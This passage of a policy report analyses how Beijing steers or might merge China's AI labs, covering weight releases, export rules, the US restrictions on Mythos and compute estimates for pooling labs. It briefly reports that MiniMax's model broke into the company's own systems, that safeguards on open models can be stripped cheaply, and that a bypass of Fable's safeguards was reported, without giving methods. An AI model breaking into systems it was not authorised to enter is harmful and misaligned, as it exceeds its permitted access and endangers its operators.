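Safety is a good explanation for MiniMax's decision. Its model had just broken into the company's own systems, which gave it reason not to publish everything, with little need for official pressure. Another recent warning came from South Korea, where hackers breached several of the largest banks in late September and early October. The report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China cites public accounts that the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool that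 ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees add that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open model for a few thousand dollars of computing.

In July, a senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to do much harm with them and the United States has better models anyway. That may be right about threats from a rival state, but the argument is weaker for criminal gangs, which need only rent some chips.

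The delayed release of weights fits a profit motive better. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model and sell access more cheaply, so the developer earns most before then. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, three months before the announcement, and uploaded its weights eleven days later. Chinese media described a dispute at Alibaba in January 2026 in which engineers wanted to publish weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. Under the draft, a lab that delays its weights can still sell API access abroad without a licence.

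The draft export rules are the most likely reason MiniMax offers the withheld capabilities only to institutions in China. They would restrict exports of AI that finds software flaws and ban exports of AI that writes malicious code. Profit doesn't explain the choice, since foreign security companies would presumably pay well for a tool that finds unknown flaws. By separating these capabilities from the public model, MiniMax also avoids having to ask whether the ban covers all of M4. Alternatively, MiniMax may trust Chinese institutions more or find them easier to check.

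There is little direct evidence that officials ordered any of this. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that lab leaders at the Shanghai AI conference in July reported no government pressure to close their models, but it suggests that openness may be less durable than they believed. The leaders had reason to be discreet, because Reuters had just reported the meetings with MOFCOM. Liu Wei, the Beijing researcher, told Global Times that the December restrictions were "self-initiated". A state newspaper would probably prefer to print that view whether or not it was true, but its favourable report suggests that officials were content with the restrictions.

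The labs may also have been trying to influence the final catalogue. While the draft is pending, a lab that shows it can hold back dangerous capabilities gives MOFCOM less reason to remove the automatic licence for open-source releases. The restraint would then be formally voluntary but partly a response to the state. Safety probably explains most of what MiniMax withheld from the public version of M4, but the public record does not show how much the rules influenced the other labs' decisions.

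### Open weights as a strategy and as a business

American critics see the move from free models to paid ones as planned. Finding 4 of the report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee calls open weights "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". It says that state policy and money support the strategy and that the stage of charging for the models has begun. The foreword cites the State Council's instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with international influence, and quotes researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with ties that are hard to break. It also notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

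Other analysts also describe a strategy, though with different aims. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. By then, developers had made over 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Wang emphasise China's shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power. If labs publish their models, developers elsewhere help to improve them, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to the models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, hopes that countries using the models will also come to accept Chinese technical standards.

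These are good reasons for Beijing to favor open weights, but they do not show that it caused the labs to publish. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that after ChatGPT appeared, many Chinese labs built their first models on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They had learned from Llama how useful open weights could be. Zhipu's flagship model was still closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, the company's product director, said in an interview that the success of DeepSeek's R1 had changed the leadership's mind, because a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. Li added that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's API unless the company was open.

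The State Council's instruction came in August 2025, after the release of R1. ByteDance has kept its best models closed without visible penalty, which suggests that publishing is not compulsory. Giving a product away to win users before charging for it is also an ordinary business plan in both the United States and China. The state seems to have noticed a commercial practice, seen its uses and begun to support it. "Deliberate strategy" describes the government's policy since 2025 reasonably well, but it poorly explains why most of the labs started publishing their weights.

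A foreign government may care less about how dependence on Chinese models arose than about its effects. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that this dependence gives the Communist Party leverage even if Beijing does nothing. The argument is stronger for APIs than for weights, because China can quickly cut off an API, while a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it. Beijing's leverage over that company is that it could withhold the next version.

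Xi Jinping endorsed open source in July 2026 but called in the same speech for AI to be secure and controllable. In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them. The October draft leans toward openness, but only through exemptions that MOFCOM could narrow in the final version or a later revision.

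### What consolidation would do to weights, papers and foreign access

If the state put the leading labs under one structure, they would not necessarily stop publishing weights. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are public bodies, and both publish models. The Chinese government has also promised AI to developing countries, and releasing open weights is an inexpensive way to keep that promise.

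The bigger change is that one body would make every release decision. At present, if Alibaba keeps a model closed, users can turn to DeepSeek or Moonshot, and Zhipu opened its models because a rival had benefited from doing so. A merged lab would have no Chinese rival to imitate or compete with, so a single cautious decision could close all of China's frontier models at once. The official in charge would also have reason to be cautious, since they might be blamed if hackers used a published model in an attack but would rarely face consequences for withholding one. The merged lab would probably publish smaller and older models and withhold its best one for a year or more, or permanently.

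Compliance Week, a trade publication, outlines how a tighter system might release a new model. Government agencies and trusted institutions would test it first. Other customers would then register under their real names and use a monitored API instead of downloading the weights. Consumers would get a reduced version later. MiniMax has already done part of this without any merger, releasing a reduced version of M4 to the public and a fuller one to selected institutions.

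The state might restrict research papers before it restricts weights, because a good paper helps other people build a better model, while weights only let them use the existing one. DeepSeek's paper on R1 explained how it had trained a model to reason, and labs around the world copied the method within weeks. A state body that wanted influence abroad without helping American competitors could keep publishing weights and say much less about how it made them. It could also classify part of the research as a state secret, which would restrict what staff may publish and where they may travel. The draft export rules are less drastic, since they exempt any technology that has already appeared in a paper.

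Foreigners would probably keep access to Chinese models over the internet. API sales bring in money and let the developer watch what customers do, and a government that wanted leverage would prefer customers it could cut off. Prices might rise because a merged lab would face less competition, although competition from American companies would limit the increase.

Users who rely on downloaded models would notice the change more slowly. Airbnb's customised Qwen models run on servers in the United States and would keep answering customers immediately after a merger. Singapore's national AI programme could also keep the model it built on Qwen. But neither would get a successor as good as the one in Beijing, and both would probably have to rebuild on another model within a year or two.

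## Whether Beijing would merge the labs, and what could trigger it

By early December 2026, no news report had described a merger of leading Chinese labs, and the field was still growing. The phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the game developer miHoYo had started building their own large models, according to The Information. Whether Beijing would reverse this growth depends partly on how much control it already has, and experts disagree about that. Some argue that the labs already serve the Party-state. Others argue that the state steers the labs and has little need to seize them. A third group sees companies and provinces competing in a rush that Beijing barely coordinates.

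### The case that the labs already serve the state

In the foreword to their November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China wrote that the developers of Chinese models increasingly "answer to Beijing". They compared the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. On this view, an American company takes a risk by relying on any supplier that Beijing could command, even if Beijing has never done so.

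Writing for the Jamestown Foundation in June 2025, Johnson predicted more specifically that companies like DeepSeek would increasingly share data, follow public procurement standards and coordinate their research with state priorities. State media had recently cited DeepSeek as an example of a company that could receive strategic financing.

The best evidence for this reading is that the law gives a lab few safe ways to refuse the security services, and that Meta and Manus quickly obeyed the order to separate. The reading is weakest where it infers what the labs actually do from what Beijing could demand. The chairmen write, for example, that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, and then that "Beijing" is using stolen intelligence to close the gap. But a lab short of chips has its own commercial reasons to copy a stronger rival, so the copying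 alone does not show that officials were behind it.

Events since June 2025 have partly tested Johnson's prediction. DeepSeek took its first outside money a year later, almost all of it from private investors, and apparently still developed its V4 models on Nvidia chips at first, despite official pressure to switch. But state investors supplied more than a quarter of its second round, and DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Huawei's chips. The company has moved in the direction Johnson expected, but more slowly and partly for its own reasons.

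### The case that steering is enough

The Cairo Review essay describes a "paradox of control": Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, but it cannot compel a lab to do frontier research well. As evidence, it cites Chinese policy documents that promote better pay, access to compute, and movement of staff between companies and research institutes. Officials preparing a takeover would have little reason to encourage researchers to change jobs.

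Yu's account of "managed pluralism" and the policy cycle Singer and Sheehan trace fit the same reading. The best evidence for steering is that the state has softened its rules or proposals when companies objected. The CAC did so with its generative AI rules in 2023, and MOFCOM's October draft was much milder than the ideas reportedly discussed in July.

This reading depends on the leadership noticing the costs of control in time and caring about them. That is not a safe assumption, because in 2021 it destroyed most of the tutoring industry in a few weeks. The theory is also hard to disprove, because any new control short of ownership, such as travel approvals, investor screening or export licences, can count as steering. The Cairo Review essay itself warns of "gradual over-steering", in which the controls become so heavy that they drive out talent and experimentation. A lab could lose most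 of its independence this way without any single event that observers would call a takeover.

### The case that nobody is really in charge

*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) argues that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as state direction has. Chinese commentators call the resulting competition "involution", meaning it is so intense that everyone works harder and nobody earns more. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% cut to the price of V4-Pro. The companies also poach one another's researchers, sometimes with offers worth millions.

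Provincial governments make this worse. Lin counts more than thirty that are backing their own preferred companies, including some based in other provinces. Anhui's AI plan cites competition with other regions as the reason for its investments, not national security or instructions from Beijing.

Some of the best evidence that provinces don't simply follow Beijing's orders comes from China's leadership. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes that Xi Jinping has questioned whether every province needs to develop "the same few things", including AI and computing power, and that the main planning agency has promised to prevent disorderly competition. Xi would have less reason to complain in public if the provinces simply did as they were told.

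But Beijing has mostly tolerated low prices and local subsidies. When it cared about the outcome, as with Manus or imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, it got its way. Lin also cites a figure of 5,100 Chinese AI firms, but disorder among thousands of small companies is weak evidence about whether officials could coordinate seven leading labs. Wasteful competition could even become a reason to merge the labs. CNR and CSR were undercutting each other abroad before the state combined them into CRRC.

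### Which of these disagreements matter

Part of the dispute is about words. When the state attaches conditions to the money, contracts and data it offers, Johnson calls it "integration" and the Cairo Review essay calls it "steering". Lin accepts that Beijing can legally compel Chinese companies, and the House chairmen do not claim that Beijing owns them. A reader could accept all of these points and still use any of the three labels.

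There are also disagreements that better information could settle.

- The House committees think one lab, Z.ai, may have a channel to an army cyber unit, while the Cairo Review essay found no evidence of deep military involvement by any lab.
- The committees link the labs' low prices to state support, while Lin describes a price war in which companies sacrifice their own margins. Full accounts from DeepSeek and Moonshot would help to show which matters more.
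- Johnson sees the Party bringing the sector under central coordination, while Lin sees Beijing struggling to do so. If provinces cut their AI spending after Xi's criticism, that would count against Lin.

Steering best describes how the central government deals with the leading labs in 2026, while the scramble better describes prices, hiring and local money. The view that the labs already serve the state is most useful as a warning about what could happen if Beijing gave a direct order, but there are few public records of such orders to the labs themselves.

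### What could push Beijing further

The Cairo Review essay names five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures. These conditions are one analyst's judgement, and the essay gives no probabilities. Even then, according to the essay, officials would first try lesser controls, including deeper Party involvement and partnerships with state companies or national labs. They would nationalize a lab only if those controls failed or the lab became "both central and unmanageable".

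One possible trigger is a lab that becomes strategically indispensable and then resists official guidance, especially on military or security work. Officials would probably first withhold permissions the lab needs. They could delay the filing of its next chatbot, refuse it chip imports or stop its founder from travelling. No such confrontation has become public in China. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia in 2025 was a mild form of resistance, and officials later adjusted their policy to allow some Nvidia chips for training.

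It is currently hard for any Chinese lab to be indispensable, because several others make comparable models and the army can use open-weight models without a lab's consent. A lab that pulled well ahead of its rivals and kept its weights closed would be much more exposed to state intervention.

A serious incident could also change Beijing's calculation. The essay's examples are a major cyberattack, help with biological weapons, social unrest and politically sensitive information that spreads beyond regulators' reach. If a chatbot caused the incident, the CAC could order it offline and inspect the company, much as it had Didi's app removed from stores in 2021. If an open-weight model caused it, officials could not recall the copies already downloaded, so they would probably restrict future releases.

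This autumn's breaches of South Korean banks, reportedly carried out with the help of a DeepSeek model, come closest to such an incident. But the victims were foreign, and the Chinese leadership might react much more strongly to a smaller incident at home. More than 500 million people in China had used AI applications by mid-2026, according to Cowhig, and the minister of state security put political risk first in his list of dangers. So far the visible tightening has come from the labs, through DeepSeek's new risk policy and the staggered releases that Ma described in December.

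War would make direct control most likely. The essay mentions a crisis over Taiwan, a military confrontation with the United States, and sanctions that threaten China's access to compute as possible triggers. Under the revised mobilization law, the government could requisition data centres once the leadership declared a mobilization. It would probably take over computing capacity before it tried to combine the labs, because mergers are slow. CRRC's took nine months formally and much longer in practice. A merged lab would also be easier for an enemy to hack or bomb.

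Beijing has not declared a mobilization over AI, but it has faced American limits on chip sales since 2022. It has responded by supporting its own chipmakers and has not merged any labs. This suggests that further chip controls would not be enough to cause a merger unless they hurt much more than the existing ones.

### An American leap

According to the Cairo Review essay, perhaps the most important trigger would be evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies whose interests differed from the state's. This trigger has also come closest to happening.

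In April 2026 the American company Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own. The company gave more than 40 organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences, rather than releasing the model to the public. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that American organisations could use Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese systems, while Chinese defenders had no access to it.

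*Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" at a Beijing conference on 24 June. He said Mythos had made finding vulnerabilities a hundred times faster, and he wanted a Chinese equivalent to deter the United States, as nuclear powers deter one another. The same day, 360 said it had already built what it called a domestic answer to Mythos (AsiaOne, *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Zhou sells security software to the government and to companies, so he had a commercial reason to warn of the threat and to promote a response to it.

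Officials seem to have shared the worry. Two people told Reuters in July that the Chinese authorities were deeply concerned that Washington might use Mythos against China, The Straits Times reported. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that the security minister's September article warned of a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. The fear has some basis, as the Cairo Review essay cites reports from early June that America's National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

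### The American limits of June 2026

Washington's own controls added to the suspicion. The US government restricted Mythos 5, a newer model, and Fable 5, a public version of it, for less than three weeks.

1. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.
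2. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
3. On 30 June the government lifted the export controls on both models, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). In early July, Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations.

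The two sides explained the order differently. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the reported way around Fable's safeguards had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find too. Lutnick's letter mentioned a broader danger, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

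The process was improvised. A senior Commerce Department official later told Congress that no other agency had conducted a review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global reported. Still, by the end of June the companies were working more closely with the government. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

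An observer in Beijing could reasonably conclude from this that Washington had begun to treat its labs as part of national defence. The Cairo Review essay reports that Chinese analysts had already concluded this from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the presence of its engineers at the National Security Agency. American analysts, in turn, often treat Beijing's steering of its labs as proof that it has effectively nationalized them.

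Each government tends to see its own controls as precautions and the other's as preparations for conflict. In June, Washington cut foreigners off from its best models to protect national security. Beijing discussed a similar restriction in July, and the House chairmen later cited the discussion as part of a Chinese plan to make foreign customers dependent. Both governments have some grounds for suspicion, since the NSA has reportedly used Mythos against Chinese networks and the Chinese army has sought DeepSeek for cyber training.

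Comparisons with nuclear weapons make this worse. The Cairo Review essay argues that they encourage governments to treat AI as a weapons programme. It cites Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who rejects the comparison because the company's chips also run video games and medical scanners. Zhou's phrase shows that the comparison has caught on in China too.

### Why Mythos has not led to a merger

The Cairo Review essay predicts that a large American lead would push Beijing toward tighter control, as does the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which China merges its labs to catch up. But in the history that Singer and Sheehan trace, the leadership loosened its rules after ChatGPT exposed China's weakness in 2022.

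Beijing's response to Mythos has had elements of both. It tightened control over who and what can leave the country, through the talks with the labs, the new exit bans and the October export draft. At home it has let the labs compete and allowed them some American chips. The main threat from ChatGPT was that China would fall behind economically, while Mythos might help someone break into its power grid, so it makes sense that security officials had more influence this time. But the advice against travel and the review of the Manus sale began before Mythos appeared, so Mythos cannot be the reason for all of the tightening.

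The labs also narrowed this gap without a merger. According to the House chairmen, Z.ai roughly matched the first version of Mythos at building exploits only five months after Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. As long as a private company can do this, Beijing has less reason to take over the labs. This argument would be much weaker if American labs made a leap that no Chinese lab could match within a year or two.

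American restrictions may also give Beijing a commercial reason to keep its labs separate. The June order gave foreign companies reason to fear losing access to American models overnight. The Cairo Review essay argues that this makes open-weight Chinese models more attractive, because nobody can switch them off. If a merger led to fewer open releases, China would lose much of that advantage.

### Losing control of compute

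The essay's remaining trigger is a company using offshore data centres, foreign cloud services or foreign investors in ways Beijing finds unacceptable. Officials would probably begin by requiring licences for computing abroad or ordering the company to bring its technology or ownership back to China.

Chinese authorities have already made Moonshot dismantle its overseas holding company and reportedly told several labs not to accept American money without clearance. They also investigated whether Manus and other startups that had moved abroad had violated export control law, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

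Beijing is less worried about where the chips are than this trigger implies. It made ByteDance and Tencent keep most of their H200 allowance outside the mainland, and the October draft would make it easy for Chinese companies to run their own data centres abroad. Beijing seems to accept foreign computing as long as Chinese companies control it and officials know about it. A lab that hid a large overseas training run would worry officials more.

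### Signs that would separate steering from consolidation

The state could combine the labs' work before announcing a merger, leaving their names, owners and products in place. Changes in how the labs operate would therefore be better evidence of a merger than changes in ownership, though most of these operational changes have a harmless version that looks similar from outside.

| What to watch | Compatible with steering | Evidence of consolidation |
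|---|---|---|
| Training clusters | Several labs rent from one state company and can go elsewhere | Officials decide whose training run goes first |
| Staff | Engineers change jobs for better pay | An agency assigns engineers from several labs to one project |
| Releases | Each lab applies separately under published rules | One body decides which lab's model comes out, and when |
| Methods | Labs learn from each other's papers | Labs must give unpublished methods or weights to rivals |
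| New entrants | Companies like Xiaomi start their own models | Regulators send newcomers to an existing lab |

Release decisions are the closest to changing, although MOFCOM's draft would still largely let companies decide when to publish weights. The restrictions that several labs adopted in December differed from lab to lab, so they are weaker evidence of a common order than identical rules starting on the same day at every lab would be.

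Staff movements may be easier to follow than computing contracts. Research papers list their authors, and a sudden run of papers co-written by engineers from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot would be hard to explain as ordinary competition. A single joint paper would not be enough evidence, because universities and public institutes routinely collaborate, as they did on the GLM model in 2021. A secret project might also stop its researchers from publishing, and several well-known names would then disappear from the literature at about the same time.

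Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent have public shareholders, so an order that seriously disrupted their business would be hard to hide for long. DeepSeek and ByteDance are private and could hide one more easily. The strongest sign that Beijing was consolidating the labs would be an official telling one lab to hand its chips or engineers to a rival, and the lab doing so. Outsiders would probably first hear of it from an unnamed employee.

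## Whether pooling the labs would speed up Chinese AI

The best-known forecast of a Chinese merger is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (April 2025). It describes month by month how AI might surpass people at every task. Its five writers meant it as a serious prediction of one possible future, though its leading companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China, are fictional.

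### The secure zone in AI 2027

In the story, American export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI compute by mid-2026, and its best lab is about six months behind. Hawks in the Party persuade the General Secretary, who distrusts software companies, to nationalize AI research. The companies first have to share information, and over the next year their best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The state builds a huge data centre, with guarded homes and offices, beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and over 80% of new chips go to the site.

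In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that the state leaves half of the compute out of the merger because it runs things like recommendation algorithms or sits in small, scattered clusters. The merger is gradual. At first the companies finish their own projects and exchange only ideas, and by the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide the work between their data centres.

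Even so, China does not take the lead. In February 2027 OpenBrain still has twice as much compute as DeepCent, and Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's latest model.

The table compares the forecast with events. Its unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Forecast in *AI 2027* | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The state starts to nationalize AI research in mid-2026 | No reported merger or nationalization of a leading lab |
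| Companies have to share what they learn | No known requirement, though labs read each other's papers and use each other's published weights |
| Over 80% of new chips go to one site | Officials have spread import licences for Nvidia's H200 chips across several companies |
| The zone has 2 million H100-equivalents by February 2027 | Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest, has about 81,000 |
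| The best Chinese lab is about six months behind | Estimates run from three to nine months |

The scenario was about right on the gap between the countries but has so far been wrong about Chinese politics. AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. It did not grade the Chinese merger, which was still in the future. If the merger slipped by the same proportion, it would begin around March 2027, so the forecast may be early rather than wrong. But there is no particular reason to expect the timing of a Party leadership decision to follow progress on AI benchmarks.

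### What pooling would add on paper

Suppose five labs have equal amounts of compute and the state gives all of it to one project. That project now has five times as much as any of the labs had before. If a lab's capacity would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, the time it would have needed to get there alone is:

ln 5 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.76 years, or about 21 months

Whether pooling the labs would speed up Chinese AI depends on how fast computing capacity is growing. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. At that pace, a fivefold increase takes 16 months. If capacity doubled every year, it would take 28 months.

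The merged project gets this jump in compute only once, and afterwards its compute grows no faster than before. The merger adds no chips to China's total, so the whole gain comes from cancelling the other four labs' work. Taking turns on a shared cluster would not produce this gain, because each lab would have five times the chips for a fifth of the time, which is the same amount of computing.

*AI 2027* attributes about half of recent progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. On that assumption, a year of progress is equivalent to a 6.25-fold increase in compute (2.5 from algorithms × 2.5 from compute), and a fivefold increase in compute is equivalent to about ten and a half months of progress.

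Even this estimate is probably too high. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced AI compute, while OpenAI had 5 to 10%. By the formula above, DeepSeek should have been 11 to 15 months behind. Yet *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, by the technology commentator Parekh (2026), put the American lead over the past two years at about three to six months. A shortage of chips seems to have delayed Chinese labs by only about a third as long as the formula predicts. If the same discount applied to pooling, a fivefold increase in compute would save three or four months.

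The discount probably exists because a lab behind the frontier can skip many failed experiments if it knows from American models what works. A Chinese lab that reached the frontier would lose this shortcut, so extra chips would be worth more to it.

### Unequal labs and compute that cannot move

Real labs are far from equal, and they don't publish full counts of their chips. The best available shares are rough.

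- DeepSeek had about a fifteenth of China's AI compute, if AI Futures Project was right that China had 15% of the world's and DeepSeek about 1%. This estimate predates DeepSeek's two funding rounds.
- Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. That is about $18 billion a year, or roughly an eighth of the 932 billion yuan that Rhodium Group expects China to spend on AI in 2026. Its share of spending is only a crude guide to its share of chips.
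- ByteDance is widely thought to be China's biggest buyer of AI chips. No firm figure is available, so the table assumes that it has a quarter of the total.

The state could not pool all of China's compute, so the table shows the gain from pooling half, as in the first stage of *AI 2027*, or two thirds, as AI Futures Project assumes for later. The months show how long compute growing 2.5-fold a year would take to produce the same gain.

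| Lab that leads the merger | If half of China's compute moves | If two thirds moves |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (a fifteenth) | 7.5 times as much, 26 months | 10 times, 30 months |
| Alibaba (an eighth) | 4 times, 18 months | 5.3 times, 22 months |
| ByteDance (a quarter, assumed) | 2 times, 9 months | 2.7 times, 13 months |

The last row matters most, because a merger adds little if it only brings DeepSeek level with a richer rival. Pooling would put the merged lab about a year of compute growth ahead of the best-equipped lab, which equals about five or six months of overall progress on the generous conversion and perhaps two on the stricter one.

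Both figures for the share of compute that could be moved are guesses. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute worldwide probably does not go to frontier AI, but there seems to be no good estimate of how Chinese companies divide theirs between research and serving customers. The chips that run Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, could move to a national project only if ByteDance let Doubao slow down or bought replacements. Officials have told companies to favour Chinese chips for inference, so many Chinese chips are probably already used to serve customers.

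Much of the compute that Chinese companies use is also abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote use of foreign data centres at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Beijing could not move these rented chips to a secure zone, and their foreign owners might stop renting to a lab that the Chinese state openly ran. The projection for 2027 may already be out of date, because Parekh reports that in November Washington moved to cut off China's access to rented chips as well as smuggled ones.

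The chips that could be moved might not work well together. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. In the notes to *AI 2027*, the merged project struggles with a mixture of chips, and its training code is slow and often fails. The stolen American model fixes most of these problems within a month or two. Real engineers would have to use their own tools and would probably take longer.

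### Horinger and the American lead

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Horinger is among the largest data centres in China by AI computing capacity, but has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China would have to combine about fourteen sites like Horinger to match Colossus 2.

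The gap between Huawei's Horinger site and the world's largest AI data center is likely to grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will go from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 by early 2028, an increase of about three quarters. If the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months, it would more than quadruple in that time. An unconfirmed second phase could bring the Horinger campus to as many as 50 buildings, but Huawei would still need chips to fill them.

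A rough calculation shows which training runs would need pooling. *AI 2027* assumes that an H100 can do 10^15 operations a second and spends 40% of its capacity on useful work. If a whole site worked on a single model, training would take about this long:

| Site | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger (81,000 H100-equivalents) | 5 weeks | 1 year | 10 years |
| Five sites of that size | 1 week | 10 weeks | 2 years |
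| Colossus 2 (about 1.16 million) | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 months |

Huawei's chips would probably run at less than 40% utilization, especially across five sites, so the Chinese training times given here are probably too short. Even so, Horinger alone could train a model that reaches the 10^26 threshold in MOFCOM's draft export rules. Pooling would matter for models that need ten or a hundred times as much computing.

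RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls can hurt a whole AI industry more easily than they can stop one training run. A country short of chips can still produce an impressive model, but it has more trouble running thousands of experiments while serving hundreds of millions of users.

How much pooling could achieve depends on how much compute China has relative to the United States, and estimates of that differ widely. AI Futures Project expected a merged Chinese project to have 10% of the world's compute and the leading American company to have 15 to 20%, which would leave China behind but close enough to compete. Liang Wenfeng gives a much lower figure, putting China's computing power at 5% of America's. AI Futures Project gave Google about 15% of the world's compute and the United States 75%, so Google had about a fifth of the American total. If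 that share and Liang's figure still hold, all of China's compute together would be a quarter of Google's.

Smuggling is one reason the totals are so uncertain. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the ratio of chips to power in *AI 2027*, that is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or more than eighteen Horingers. Liang may therefore be too pessimistic, though he knows more than most outsiders about what Chinese labs can use.

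A merger would not increase the supply of new chips, even if one lab received all of Huawei's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Nvidia's total output of AI computing power is about 25 times Huawei's. The main limit on Huawei's output until 2028 is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028.

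Estimates of how far Chinese models trail are rough too. Brookings puts the gap at "several months or more". In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) forecast in late November that it could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and an American crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Comparing release dates can understate the gap, because an American lab may have had a model for months before releasing it.

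Under the most generous conversion, pooling the labs would gain five or six months, enough to close much of a nine-month gap. The stricter conversion gives a gain of two months, which would hardly be noticeable.

### What a merged lab might do better

The strongest argument for pooling is that compute limits research as well as training, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI systems as good as the best human researchers made the research workforce 1,000 times larger. In the model, progress became only 25 times faster because the systems had to wait for compute. The project also notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. This is actual spending rather than a modelled result, so it is better evidence that a leading lab finds chips more valuable than extra people.

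Larger training runs are the surest gain from pooling, because the combined labs could put more computing power into a single run, but nobody knows how much they would help. In early 2026 AI Futures Project guessed, with great uncertainty, that no leading company had trained a model substantially larger than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. Models still improved a great deal over that year. If the guess was right, the American labs needed other things more than a single enormous run.

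Chinese companies can also build large clusters without a merger. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, a company outside the leading group has already done at least one large run by itself.

China's labs duplicate work, because several teams prepare similar data and train similar models, but it is harder to determine how much a merger would save. The labs already learn a lot from one another's papers and weights, and from hiring one another's staff. Lin notes that China's leading labs are all within a two-hour flight of one another. A merged lab would mainly gain what people don't publish, such as small engineering tricks and failed experiments. Knowing about a rival's failures could save a lot of compute,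 but nobody has measured how much.

The argument that pooling would protect secrets is weaker for China than for the United States. In *AI 2027*, cutting the zone off from outside networks helps it survive American cyberattacks. But AI Futures Project thinks that the United States is probably ahead in algorithms, and that all the leading labs pick up one another's methods. A country that is behind usually gains more from leaks than it loses. Better security would become more valuable if a Chinese lab discovered something the Americans did not have, but for now this benefit is conjecture.

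### What a merger might slow down

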